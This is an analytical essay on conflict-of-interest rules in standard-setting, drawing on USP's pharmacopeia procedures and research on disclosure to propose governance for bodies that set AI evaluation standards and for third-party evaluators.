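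Rules about majorities suit a standards group with a dozen members better than an evaluation team of three, where one conflicted person may be the only one who understands the system under test. A small team could have an outsider review that person's work.

AI standards groups could learn more about their own rules by copying the Japanese test votes. Members barred from a decision would record how they would have voted, both before and after the discussion, and the group would publish the totals next to the official result. Barred members might still cast strict votes to look good. But if eligible voters kept moving towards the barred members' position during discussion, the group would have some reason to think taking away their vote was not enough.

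## How a pharmacopeia uses industry experts while limiting their power

A pharmacopeia is a book of tests and limits that medicines must meet. Each entry, or monograph, sets out how to confirm that a substance is what the label claims, how strong it must be and how much of each impurity it may contain. The people who know how to measure these things for a particular drug mostly work for the company that makes it. The evidence for a monograph therefore often has to come from companies, whereas a medical guideline panel can usually find its evidence in published trials without their help.

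The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) is a private nonprofit that has written drug standards for more than 200 years. Its standards have had a role in federal law since 1906, according to USP's *FAQs*. A drug named in USP's compendium now counts as adulterated if its strength, quality or purity falls below the USP standard, unless the label plainly states the difference. The FDA enforces this rule, and USP has no part in enforcement, according to its *Legal Recognition* page. But a vote by one of USP's committees can decide whether a company may keep selling its product unchanged.

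### Who runs USP and who pays for it

USP's highest body is its Convention, which USP (2026) describes as more than 450 organisations from over 50 countries, representing manufacturing, government, universities and patient advocacy. The Convention elects a Board of Trustees and, every five years, a Council of Experts. Each Council member chairs an Expert Committee that approves standards. Committee members are unpaid and work about three and a half hours a week, according to USP's *Frequently Asked Questions*. USP aims for a balance of people from industry, universities, health care and regulators, but takes the most qualified applicants regardless of employer. Unlike many medical panels, it has no limit on industry members.

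Salaried staff hold a good deal of power at USP, although *About the U.S. Pharmacopeia* describes the governing bodies as "composed entirely of volunteers". The chief executive or a designee chairs the Council, and USP names its chief science officer, Fouad Atouf, as the current chair. The chair approves every appointment to an Expert Committee, can remove ordinary members for cause and makes the final decision on conflicts of interest.

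USP took in $353.7 million in the year to June 2024. Of this, $311.3 million (88%) came from "program services", the tax-form category for paid work, and another 9% came from contributions, according to ProPublica's *United States Pharmacopeial Convention Inc*. USP says its income comes "primarily" from sales of publications and reference standards, which are samples of known identity and quality that a laboratory tests alongside its own product. The tax data don't list reference standards separately, so 88% is best read as an upper limit on their share. Manufacturers are presumably the main buyers, since their products have to pass the tests.

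These sales make USP dependent on the industry it sets standards for, though probably not on any one company. A manufacturer that dislikes a monograph can't easily punish USP by refusing to buy the sample, because it needs the sample to test its product against that monograph. But the sales also give USP a reason to prefer tests that require its samples. Rules about individual experts wouldn't remove this conflict of interest, because it belongs to the organisation.

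### Where the drafts come from

USP (2026) says it relies on manufacturers' scientific information "as a matter of policy". It reports that in most cases the company that holds the licence for a medicine works with the Expert Committee on the monograph. Drafts can also come from other sponsors or from USP's own laboratories, but USP does not give the percentage that comes from each source.

USP relies on industry mainly because it cannot see the files it would need to work alone. A company applying to sell a drug gives the FDA detailed information about its methods and impurities, which the FDA typically cannot share. In the talk *Strengthening Your Compendial Strategy*, Vankoski (2025), USP's director of industry engagement, encourages companies to supply this information themselves. Companies can decline, but they must still comply with the resulting monograph. A company that declines may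 find that its approved product no longer meets the standard, and Vankoski warns that the mismatch could last for an unpredictable time.

USP also rewards donors through its *Donor Recognition Program*. A company that donates an eligible new method can receive $2,000 in credits for reference standards or training, a trivial sum for a drug company. *Our Donations Journey*, a presentation by a USP vice president (Feaster, 2022), mentions a more valuable benefit: donors' "analytical methods and specifications can set the quality benchmark for products".

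A benchmark based on one company's methods can serve the public well, because the company knows its product best, but it can also help the company against competitors. Vankoski suggests submitting data about five years after a drug's launch or five years before generic copies arrive, so the monograph may be in place by the time competitors need to meet it. A test built around the original maker's process could fail an equally safe version from a competitor. The original maker may therefore want a standard stricter than patients need, and a committee that watches only for leniency would miss this.

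Relying on manufacturers can also leave standards out of date. Pink Sheet's *USP Still Has a Long Way to Go in Updating Excipient Monographs* reports that USP officials estimated they had modernised only about 10% of the high-priority monographs for excipients, a drug's inactive ingredients. The officials had received "minimal" input from industry. Contract laboratories and universities could also propose standards, but PharmTech (2011) reported that USP would accept their proposals only case by case.

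### What a conflicted expert may do

USP's *Rules and Procedures of the 2025-2030 Council of Experts* (approved February 9, 2026) define a conflict as any financial or personal interest that would prevent an expert from judging impartially, or would appear to. Experts must report a possible conflict before working on or discussing the matter. Anyone who fails to submit a disclosure statement may not take part at all.

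Members of Expert Committees serve as individuals and may not represent an employer or any other outside interest. They also may not give an employer access to their USP email. USP forms Expert Panels for particular tasks. These panels only advise, and their members may speak for a company as long as they declare it. At least one member of the committee that will receive the advice must sit on the panel.

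| | Expert Committee member | Expert Panel member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Represent an employer | No | Yes, if declared |
| Discuss a matter despite a conflict | Yes, if declared | Yes, if declared |
| Work on that matter | Yes, but not with primary responsibility | Yes, if declared |
| Chair the discussion despite a conflict | No | Yes, if declared |
| Vote to approve the standard | Only without a conflict | Not as a panel member |

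If a committee chair has a conflict of interest, the vice chair takes over. If the vice chair has one too, the members without conflicts choose one of themselves to lead the discussion.

The panels have the advantage of not relying on their members to be impartial. A drug company's employee on an Expert Committee has to set aside her employer's interests, and nobody can check whether she has. On a panel, she can argue for those interests openly. The committee receives the panel's advice with a disclosure of the members' relevant interests, and can take her position into account.

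People outside USP learn much less about experts' conflicts of interest than insiders do. USP shows disclosure statements only to staff and fellow volunteers, and not to the public or government representatives unless the law compels it. Minutes must record any conflict and abstention, and anyone may ask for the minutes. But USP withholds the minutes of closed parts of a meeting, and a chair may close a meeting to discuss experts' conduct. An outsider may therefore be unable to find out who abstained or why, and has to trust USP's staff to have handled the conflict properly.

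### One standard from draft to appeal

If a manufacturer proposes a new test for an impurity in its blood pressure drug, for example, USP staff judge how relevant and urgent the request is and whether the data support it. They can then begin work themselves, send the request to the Expert Committee for a decision, or ask an Expert Panel for advice.

Government liaisons, mostly from the FDA, also see the draft. A liaison may comment on any part of a standard, join confidential discussions and consult colleagues at the agency, but may not vote. Liaisons must leave when experts discuss confidential details of their own conflicts of interest. They are a useful check on the manufacturer because the FDA holds the applications that USP cannot see. According to Vankoski, FDA staff review a draft partly against the approved applications they know about, so they can object to a bad limit without disclosing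 a company's application.

USP then publishes the proposal in its online *Pharmacopeial Forum* and allows at least 90 days for comments. Comments and their senders' names are public unless the sender marks them as confidential. The committee can change the proposal in response, but it must hold a second round of comment if the changes add new or stricter requirements. This rule protects manufacturers from surprises, but it also lets a committee relax a limit after the comment period without giving the public another chance to object.

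The committee votes by ballot, and the vote is valid if a majority of members return their ballots. Abstentions count towards that majority. On a committee of 15, eight ballots are enough, so if three of the eight members who return them abstain because of conflicts of interest, five people decide. An approved standard normally becomes official six months after publication.

Anyone may appeal a standard within 60 days of its publication. The Council's chair has 30 days to dismiss the appeal, send the standard back to the committee that approved it or refer the case to the full Council. At a Council hearing, a member of that committee may join the deliberation but not the vote. A final appeal goes to seven people: the Convention's president, three Council members and three trustees.

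The people hearing an appeal mainly consider whether the committee followed a fair process. They may review some questions of fact, but not scientific judgement, so a company can't overturn a limit by appealing to friendlier experts. A critic who thinks the committee got the science wrong has to start over by requesting a revision. USP also has a faster route for errors and urgent safety problems, which does not always include public comment and does not allow an appeal.

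### When only the manufacturer understands the test

Suppose one company makes a complicated injectable drug, and one of its chemists designed the only reliable test for a harmful impurity. She is one of 11 members of the Expert Committee. The company's draft would allow 0.5% of the impurity, and its batches contain about 0.4%. Some members would prefer a limit of 0.2%, but only the chemist knows whether the test can measure an amount that small.

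She must declare her conflict and may not vote or lead the work, but she may explain the test. She tells the committee that results become unreliable below 0.3%. This may well be true, and it also saves her employer from changing how it makes the drug. The other ten members vote for 0.5%, and she has kept most of her influence despite losing her vote.

Finding a second source for the one fact that matters would be better than sending the chemist out for the whole discussion, which would leave ten people guessing. USP's scientific staff and volunteers can run extra laboratory tests, so they could try the method on samples containing 0.2%. An FDA liaison might notice if her account didn't fit the company's application. The Council's chair could also set up a panel, where the chemist would speak openly for the company and academic chemists could question her. Public comment would probably help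 less than usual, because no competing manufacturer has its own data. If nobody else can repeat the test, the committee could approve the limit, record that it rests on one company's evidence and return to it once a second laboratory has learned the method. The 2026 rules would allow this but do not require it.

### The compounders' objection

Recusal is harder to apply when a standard affects everyone in a profession. Compounding pharmacists prepare medicines for individual patients whose needs no mass-produced drug meets, and USP sets standards for their work. In *To Provide Input On The Proposed Number And Types Of Expert Committees* (2024), the National Community Pharmacists Association (NCPA), which represents independent pharmacies, objected to USP's conflict rules. It complained that past experts on the compounding committee were consultants with no day-to-day experience of compounding,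 and that USP's bylaws kept practising compounders off it. NCPA asked USP to require at least ten years of recent compounding experience and to delete the bylaw on recusal.

The complaint is partly justified. A drug company's employee has a conflict of interest over her employer's products but can vote on many others. A compounding pharmacist has a financial interest in almost every compounding standard, since stricter rules on cleaning or testing will cost him money. If that counts as a conflict, he can attend every meeting but hardly ever vote. Consultants who help pharmacies follow the standards may also have an interest, because complicated standards create more work for them.

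NCPA's proposal to delete the bylaw goes too far, however. The bylaw covers every officer, trustee and expert, so deleting it would let a drug company's employee vote on the standard for her own company's drug. Under the 2026 rules, people with a conflict can still serve on a committee, and a practising compounder can sit on an Expert Panel or even chair it. NCPA's letter does not include the number of consultants on the committee or an example of a standard that they got wrong. A narrower change would let experts vote despite an interest that their whole profession shares, while still barring a pharmacist who sells the equipment a new standard would require from voting on it. USP could limit the number of voters with a shared interest so that the people who bear the cost of a rule could not pass or block it by themselves.

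The 2020-2025 bylaw that NCPA quoted kept a conflicted expert out of the "final deliberation" as well as the vote. The 2026 rules let a conflicted committee member join discussions and do not mention final deliberation. If the bylaw remains in force, the natural reading is that the member leaves after giving information and before the committee settles its view, because the rules may not conflict with the bylaws. USP's *2020-2025 Council of the Convention* gives the job of checking this to a body whose members include an FDA official and a trade association for generic drug makers. But a chair who followed only the 2026 rules could let the conflicted member stay until the ballots went out.

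The difference would matter for the impurity test. If the chemist left before the final deliberation, the other ten would find it much easier to talk frankly about whether they believed her.

### Outside experts or the regulator's own staff

A standard-setting body could have its own employees write the drafts instead of outside experts. The FDA does this for its guidance on how to design drug trials, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) relies on outside experts. *Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from the European Medicines Agency* (Boesen, Gøtzsche and Ioannidis, 2024) compared the two for psychiatric drugs. An FDA officer told the researchers that employees draft the guidance and are generally not allowed to have financial conflicts, although some may hold interests of up to $15,000. At the EMA, a working party of experts writes the draft and a committee adopts it. In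 2021, 781 of the agency's 3,868 experts (20%) declared direct or indirect interests.

That figure mixes company shares and consulting with weaker ties, such as research funding that goes to an expert's institution, and it does not show who worked on what. To find out, Boesen and colleagues requested the declarations behind 13 guidelines in February 2020. They received the first documents two years and nine months later, and eventually had declarations for three guidelines. Between 14% and 18% of the adopting committee's members had industry ties. One member had recently worked for the drug company Lundbeck on two schizophrenia drugs, and Lundbeck was among the companies that commented on the draft schizophrenia guideline. It is unclear whether this person worked on the guideline, and the EMA never sent declarations for the working party that drafted it. The EMA does put current declarations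 online for a year, which is more than USP does.

Having employees draft guidance removes some conflicts of interest, but they may still be influenced by the prospect of a better-paid job in industry, which several FDA officers have gone on to take. Boesen and colleagues point out that nobody has assessed how industry influence affects this type of guidance, so it is hard to tell which agency's method produces better results. The FDA can draft its own guidance partly because companies must send it their data to get a drug approved. An AI agency without similar powers might still have to ask developers how their models work, even if its staff had no conflicts of interest.

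### Heparin, and what nobody has measured

In 2008, investigators found a contaminant, over-sulfated chondroitin sulfate, in supplies of the blood thinner heparin. Vankoski reports that USP responded to this urgent health risk by developing methods and reference standards to help detect the contaminant. This suggests a technical failure in which the existing tests were not good enough at catching it. USP similarly added a methanol test to its monograph for alcohol in response to contaminated hand sanitisers.

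A conflict of interest can contribute to a technical failure. Ruling that out for heparin would require knowing whether any expert had proposed a better test before 2008, who opposed it and who employed those opponents. Vankoski's account does not cover this. The tests may also have fallen short because of where the data came from, even if no expert favoured an employer. A manufacturer's data mostly describe the impurities that its normal process produces, and a committee working from those data may not think to test for something that a dishonest supplier has added. If so, keeping conflicted members from voting would not have helped.

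USP's rules have long been in use, but neither the rules nor USP's descriptions of them cite any study of whether recusal changes a standard. USP's history does show that manufacturers and regulators will work with a private body that listens to industry experts but denies them a vote on their own products. This matters for AI because people setting up a similar body might fear that companies would refuse to work with it. But it is weak evidence that the rules prevent bias, since a body that quietly favoured industry could last just as long.

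USP could use its own records to compare the limits in each manufacturer's draft monograph with those the committee approved, and check whether committees change those limits more often when the manufacturer's employees have to leave the final deliberation. The comparison would be imperfect, since some drugs are more contentious than others, but it would be more informative than counting years of use.

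### A voting committee for AI evaluation standards

A body writing standards for AI evaluation could put developers' engineers on advisory panels and let them speak openly for their employers. A separate committee of measurement researchers and other experts without ties to developers would vote. If the committee were setting the number of attempts a tester should make, an engineer from OpenAI could explain what a thousand attempts would cost and whether they reveal much that a hundred do not. She would then leave, and the committee would discuss her evidence and choose a number. Staff from CAISI or AISI could serve as liaisons who could comment but not vote.

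Developers would have less reason to cooperate than drug companies do. A manufacturer that withholds its data from USP risks being held to a legally binding standard that its product fails, whereas a developer can ignore a voluntary AI standard. Until laws or large customers require compliance, developers may ask for votes in return for their help, and the standards body will find it hard to refuse.

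USP's way of raising money would also be riskier in AI. A standards body could sell private test sets to developers, much as USP sells reference samples. But there are only a few frontier developers, so one of them might provide a third of the body's income. Losing that customer would reduce its income far more than losing one drug company reduces USP's.

The compounders' problem would probably also return, since evaluators earn their living from evaluation. Barring all of them from voting might leave a committee on which nobody had ever tested an unreleased model. A more sensible rule would give evaluators a minority of the votes and bar only those who work for a developer affected by the standard or sell the test under discussion.

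An AI body should depart from USP's rules in a few places. It should publish its voters' interests and give the final decision on conflicts of interest to someone who is not responsible for the organisation's income. It should hold a second round of comment when a committee loosens a proposal, because a weaker test would often save developers money. Ninety days of comment and six months' notice may be too slow for AI, so the body would need something like USP's faster route. To stop developers from using that route to weaken tests, any urgent change that made a test easier could lapse after a few months unless the committee approved it again after public comment.

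## What disclosure achieves and where it fails

Disclosure means telling someone else about a conflict of interest, as an AI standards body would do if it published its voters' interests. The disclosure may be public or limited to insiders, as at USP, which keeps its experts' statements confidential.

Disclosure might help in three ways. Readers might trust a finding less or adjust it for bias. People might turn down a payment because they would have to reveal it. An authority might learn enough to keep someone off a project. People often cite evidence for one effect as if it supported the others, but each can occur alone. A public list of payments could persuade doctors to refuse free dinners even if no patient ever read it, and a committee chair can send a member out of the room because of a form the public never sees.

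### Can readers correct for a conflict?

The best-known experiments on discounting began with *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which students guessed the value of six jars of coins with advice from other students. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and the rest earned more when it was too high. For about half of the advisers who gained from high guesses, the guesser could read about this incentive in a note in large bold type under the advice.

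Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results for the 147 students. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
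| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when their conflict was disclosed. Guessers then discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice was $4 higher.

The evidence that the advice got worse is stronger than the evidence that guessers lost money, since the difference in their earnings fell just short of statistical significance. The jars also complicated the results, because even students with no reason to lie tended to guess too low, so an exaggerated suggestion could accidentally bring a guesser closer to the truth. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were often far off.

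*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) instead used the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which people could estimate better. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. The 261 participants stayed in the same pairs for four rounds and received some feedback. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed one and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in handwriting. This time, guessers who were told of the conflict discounted the advice significantly, but they still earned less than guessers who were not told.

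Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two reasons why advisers might behave worse after disclosure. Some may expect listeners to discount their advice, and exaggerate to compensate. Others may feel that misleading a listener is less wrong once the listener has been warned, which is called moral licensing. The second explanation has better support. In a follow-up experiment, people judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. A test of the first explanation gave mixed results, because some advisers exaggerated more after disclosure while a smaller group held back for fear of looking biased.

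Listeners correct too little partly because a number they have seen or heard influences their estimates even when they know it is unreliable. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some first read a warning that whoever supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high. The warnings made no significant difference. Listeners also learn from a disclosure only that a conflict exists, and to correct properly they would need to know how much it changed the advice.

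### Why the experiments disagree

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found the same harmful effect with a different task. Advisers who knew the number of filled dots in a grid overstated it by 29 on average when their conflict of interest was secret, and by 92 when they had to disclose it. But *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. Its advisers did not think deception was more acceptable after a disclosure, which is evidence against moral licensing.

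Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, or when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers often knew the narrow range containing the true answer and gave advice outside it. Real advisers usually face uncertain questions and can believe their own biased answers. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is a good explanation for much of the disagreement.

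Reputation may not be enough either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) found that advisers' concern for their reputations reduced biased advice only when there was no disclosure.

The effect of disclosure may also depend on professional norms. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that disclosure improved advice where advisers thought they should put clients first, and worsened it where self-interest was normal. This is encouraging for AI evaluators, who generally see themselves as working for the public. But Cain and Banker argue that some of Sah's experiments again involved obvious lies, so those experiments may show only that disclosure discourages lying.

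Disclosure is least likely to help with the evaluations that readers have the fewest other ways of checking. If an evaluator publishes a benchmark score for a public model, others can rerun the test, and a false score could embarrass the evaluator. But if an evaluator spends three weeks inside a company and concludes that an unreleased model poses little danger, outsiders can't easily tell bias from honest judgement.

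### When listeners trust the adviser more

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. In one of Sah's experiments, people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. When a conflicted adviser recommended the worse lottery, 52% of people chose it if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Those who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable depriving the adviser of his reward or implying that he was dishonest. In a similar experiment, 84% chose the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when a third party disclosed it.

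Most readers of an AI evaluation never meet the evaluator, so they would feel little of this pressure, but an official who works with the same few evaluators every month might feel it. She could limit it by reading their disclosures on a public website and making her decision when they are not present.

Readers may also mistake a conflict for a qualification. Sah and colleagues examined more than 250 recorded consultations with men who had early prostate cancer. When surgeons admitted a bias towards surgery, 71% of their patients had surgery, compared with 26% of other surgeons' patients. The groups may have differed in other ways, but an experiment with about 450 men found a smaller effect in the same direction (74% against 65%). The men took the admission as a sign of expertise. Readers could likewise take an evaluator's disclosure that she used to work at OpenAI as a sign of expertise,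 and she probably does know more about OpenAI's models.

### What experts and patients do with real disclosures

Many readers of AI evaluation reports are experts, who might be better than students guessing about coins at discounting for conflicts of interest. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, tested this at a medical journal. They randomly chose which of 838 expert reviewers would see the conflict-of-interest disclosures for the papers they were judging. Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, and the others gave 2.70.

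Papers whose authors had conflicts scored 2.96 with disclosure and 2.85 without. Within the margin of error, disclosure could have lowered scores by at most about 0.05 points. Reviewers said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them. But when asked what score they would have given in the other group, they gave almost the same one.

This is probably the best evidence on how experts would read an AI evaluator's disclosure, because the reviewers were doing their ordinary work. They may have had good reason not to change their scores, since they could examine a paper's methods directly and a conflicted researcher can run a good trial. Readers of an AI evaluation often can't see the full prompts, logs or model, so they have more reason to care who did the work. But they would also find it harder to decide how much to discount the findings.

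Patients did not react much either. Rose, Sah and colleagues worked with the Cleveland Clinic to send patients letters before appointments, disclosing any industry relationship worth $20,000 or more that their doctor had (*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, 2021). Sah reports that the trial included just over 1,900 patients and that 57% knew about their doctor's conflict afterwards. The letters made no significant difference to trust or missed appointments. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had changed their opinion of the doctor. Patients were perhaps reluctant to think badly of a doctor they could not easily replace, and a government with only two or three capable evaluators might be similarly reluctant to think badly of one.

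Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, found that disclosure improved laypeople's decisions when an unbiased adviser was also available, but that people were poor judges of when they needed one. Loewenstein and colleagues are more cautious about second opinions. In their experiments, disclosure seemed to work only when people received both opinions at once, knew which of the two advisers had a conflict of interest, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

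Disclosure can also lead people to discount sound advice. Robertson found that disclosures may hurt laypeople in most cases, where the conflicted advice is not biased. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 participants on advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. They call the resulting loss of trust a "disclosure penalty". An honest AI evaluator might lose trust this way while a less careful one with nothing to declare did not.

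### Does disclosure deter people from taking on conflicts?

Disclosure worked much better in experiments where advisers could refuse the conflict. In a second experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between earning $5 if the listener was accurate and $10 if the listener guessed far too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose their choice. The average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8 too high, and the share of listeners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, the share choosing the conflict fell similarly, from 39% to 16%.

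So disclosure may deter people from taking on conflicts they can avoid, but make advice worse when they can't avoid them. The advisers in these experiments knew about the disclosure before they chose and were giving up only a few dollars, unlike an engineer who already owns shares worth a million dollars.

A disclosure rule might well discourage AI evaluators from accepting shares, consulting work or paid trips, because they can refuse these and still do the evaluation. But they need access to the model. Disclosing that the developer controls this access is useful, but it doesn't let evaluators avoid the conflict of interest.

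The largest real-world test of deterrence comes from American medicine. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug and device companies to report what they give to doctors, including items worth only about $10. The government began publishing the reports in 2014 in a searchable database called Open Payments. By 2016, the database covered about 546,000 doctors (Dunn, Coiera and colleagues, 2016, *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*).

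*Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises research showing that the federal law had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. A study of states with their own public disclosure laws similarly found that payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Disclosure may have deterred doctors who cared little about a free lunch but not those who earned substantial amounts, and the larger payments are likely to matter more.

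Evidence on prescribing is also hard to interpret. A disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and cholesterol-lowering statins. This suggests that disclosure can change what doctors do, not just what companies pay them. But prescriptions fell for both branded and generic drugs. If the law had only weakened the influence of companies selling branded drugs, some patients might have switched to generics. Doctors may have become more cautious about prescribing in general, which could be good or bad for their patients.

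These changes may have happened because doctors and companies reacted to the possibility that a journalist or employer would look up the payments. Searches by the public probably did not cause them. Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website that publishes the payment data.

### How much people leave out

Readers can't discount a conflict they don't know about. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) compared 45 Danish guidelines with a public list of doctors with ties to drug companies. Danish doctors needed official permission before accepting work from these companies. Of the guidelines' 254 authors, 135 (53%) had conflicts, and only two guidelines had no conflicted authors. Yet just one guideline carried a conflict statement, which covered three of its four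 authors.

Probably nobody asked the 132 doctors about conflicts, so their omissions do not show that they lied. Six of the 14 medical societies had instructions for writing guidelines, and none of those instructions mentioned conflicts. A rule can quickly increase disclosure. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Shnier, Lexchin and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of German guidelines with disclosures rose from 8% to 95% after an association of medical societies introduced new rules in 2010.

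Disclosure statements may also be inaccurate. Shnier and colleagues looked at 48 people who had worked on more than one Canadian guideline and found that 20 had declared different conflicts in different guidelines. Some had probably taken on new work in between or filled in a different form. But a reader with only one of the guidelines would not know what was missing.

A disclosure statement can also be complete and still not be very informative. In *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology*, Wyssa, Tramèr and Elia (2019) examined 110 guidelines, 70 of which published disclosures. Of those 70, 27 reported no conflicts, and only two of the other 43 described how a conflict might have affected the recommendations. The share of guidelines publishing disclosures rose from 28% in 2007–2010 to 87% in 2015–2018, but there is no evidence that the disclosures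 became more informative.

Disclosures also tend to get lost when other people repeat a finding. Dunn and colleagues cite a study of 425 newspaper articles about the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Only three of the articles mentioned the competing interests of the academics they quoted. Most people who hear about an AI evaluation will also hear of it through a news story or a developer's announcement, and may never see the evaluator's own disclosure.

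### Giving an authority the facts

To act on conflicts of interest, an authority needs reasonably complete information about them, a rule for deciding which ones matter, and someone willing to apply that rule. For example, the 20 members of the committee that advised the US government on its 2020 dietary guidelines submitted financial disclosure forms, and ethics officials concluded that none of the entries prevented anyone from serving.

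In *Conflicts of interest for members of the US 2020 dietary guidelines advisory committee* (2022), Mialon, Serodio and colleagues searched public sources and found that 19 of the committee's 20 members had ties to food or drug companies. The members' disclosure forms were supposed to be on the guidelines' website, but the researchers could not find them.

The study does not show that the officials made a mistake. It counted ties from any point in a member's career, including research papers for which a company had funded only a co-author. The officials were looking for interests that would legally prevent someone from serving. Some of the researchers also worked for campaign groups. But without the forms, outsiders could not tell whether the officials had applied a sensible rule or approved everyone. An authority may therefore need to publish the reasons for its decisions as well as collect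 disclosures.

Guideline panels rarely explain how the organisers handled a conflict of interest or a sponsor. Wyssa and colleagues judged that 55 of the guidelines they reviewed should have done so, and six did. An AI evaluator could add a sentence such as "one reviewer owned shares in the developer and did not work on the scoring". Readers would learn much more from this than from the shareholding alone.

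### Asking the payer instead

Self-declaration depends on people remembering their conflicts, recognising them as conflicts and being willing to report them. A register filled in by payers avoids some of these problems, because a company's accounts show whom it paid and the company can report a payment even if the recipient considers it irrelevant. Anyone can then compare the register with the recipients' own declarations.

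Registers also have gaps. The Danish list was partly self-reported because it depended on doctors applying for permission, although the law also required companies to report. It omitted payment amounts, single speaking fees and conference expenses, and it deleted ties when they ended. Bindslev and colleagues checked other sources for 30 authors who had appeared to have no conflicts, and found three whose earlier ties had already been removed from the list. Dunn and colleagues recommend that a register keep a public history of changes, use consistent categories and let institutions update it automatically.

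They also want journals, funders and employers to require registration. A voluntary register for doctors in the United Kingdom had just over 250 entries when they wrote. The larger size of the United States falls far short of explaining the difference between those 250 entries and its 546,000 doctors.

A payer's records don't show that someone hopes for a job, has a close friend at the company or has spent ten years defending a theory. Self-declaration is often the only practical way to learn about these interests.

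### Free credits and friends at the company

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed three out of 100 dangerous tasks, and discloses that the developer supplied $500,000 in free model credits. A reader can't use the disclosure to correct the score. The evaluator may have been lenient to keep the credits, but the credits also paid for more attempts, which usually makes a test better at finding dangerous abilities. An evaluator with no credits might have stopped after ten tasks and found nothing, so a reader who trusted the evaluator with fewer ties could end up believing the weaker test.

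She could do more if she knew how much of the evaluator's testing depended on the credits, whether the developer could withdraw them during the work, and whether an evaluator without credits got a similar result. The last would help most, because it would give her a second finding to compare with the first.

A statement that staff have friends at the company is even harder to use. In such a small field, most evaluators could probably make the same statement, so it wouldn't help a reader choose between them. It could also mean anything from an old classmate to a spouse. The details would be more useful to the manager running the evaluation. If the lead tester's best friend designed the safeguard under test, the manager could give that part to someone else. It would be better for staff to report friendships fully to the manager, and for the evaluator to publish only the serious ones, along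 with what it did about them. A checklist like the one in AEF-1 could prompt people to report ties they would otherwise forget.

The wording of a disclosure might matter a little. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when they learned that the law required the adviser to disclose the conflict. Without that information, they may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty. An evaluator could state that a standard or contract requires its disclosure, but readers would still not know how much to discount the result.

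### A register of developers' payments to evaluators

Under a payer-side register, each frontier AI developer would have to list what it gives to third-party evaluators and their staff. The list could include fees, grants, free credits, travel and shares, with the recipient, date and value of each. Developers would value credits at the price an ordinary customer pays. They could also report when they hire someone who recently evaluated their models.

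A register would be much easier to run than Open Payments, because there are few frontier developers and evaluators. It would also reveal payments that the 2026 map of evaluation funding could have missed. For example, an evaluator might truthfully state that it takes no cash from developers, while the register shows that one company gave it $2 million in credits and a competitor gave it $50,000. A government comparing the evaluator's reports on the two companies would want to know about this difference.

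The register would be most useful to people who can act on it. A standards body could check a prospective voter's form against it, and a journalist could look for payments an evaluator had failed to mention. Few members of the public would read it, but the American evidence suggests that a little-read register can still change some behaviour. The evidence also suggests that developers might stop giving small gifts and pay a few favoured evaluators more.

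Some money would still go unreported. A developer's founder might donate his own money to a charity that then funds an evaluator, and the donation would not appear in the developer's accounts. To capture these donations, the register would need reports from senior executives and major shareholders, and charities would have to name the donors behind their grants to evaluators. That would be more intrusive, and some donors would probably give less. Developers might also object that an entry could reveal a confidential test of an unreleased model. Publishing entries a few months late would largely solve this.

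### Is disclosure worth having anyway?

Defenders of disclosure can reasonably reply that it is cheap and that other safeguards depend on it. A chair can't recuse a member whose shares she doesn't know about, and nobody can enforce a limit on conflicted voters without knowing who has a conflict. Research also depends on disclosure, since most of the studies comparing conflicted and unconflicted guideline panels used it to tell the two apart. Even Loewenstein and colleagues, who doubt that disclosure does much to protect people, call it "inherently desirable" because people deserve accurate information.

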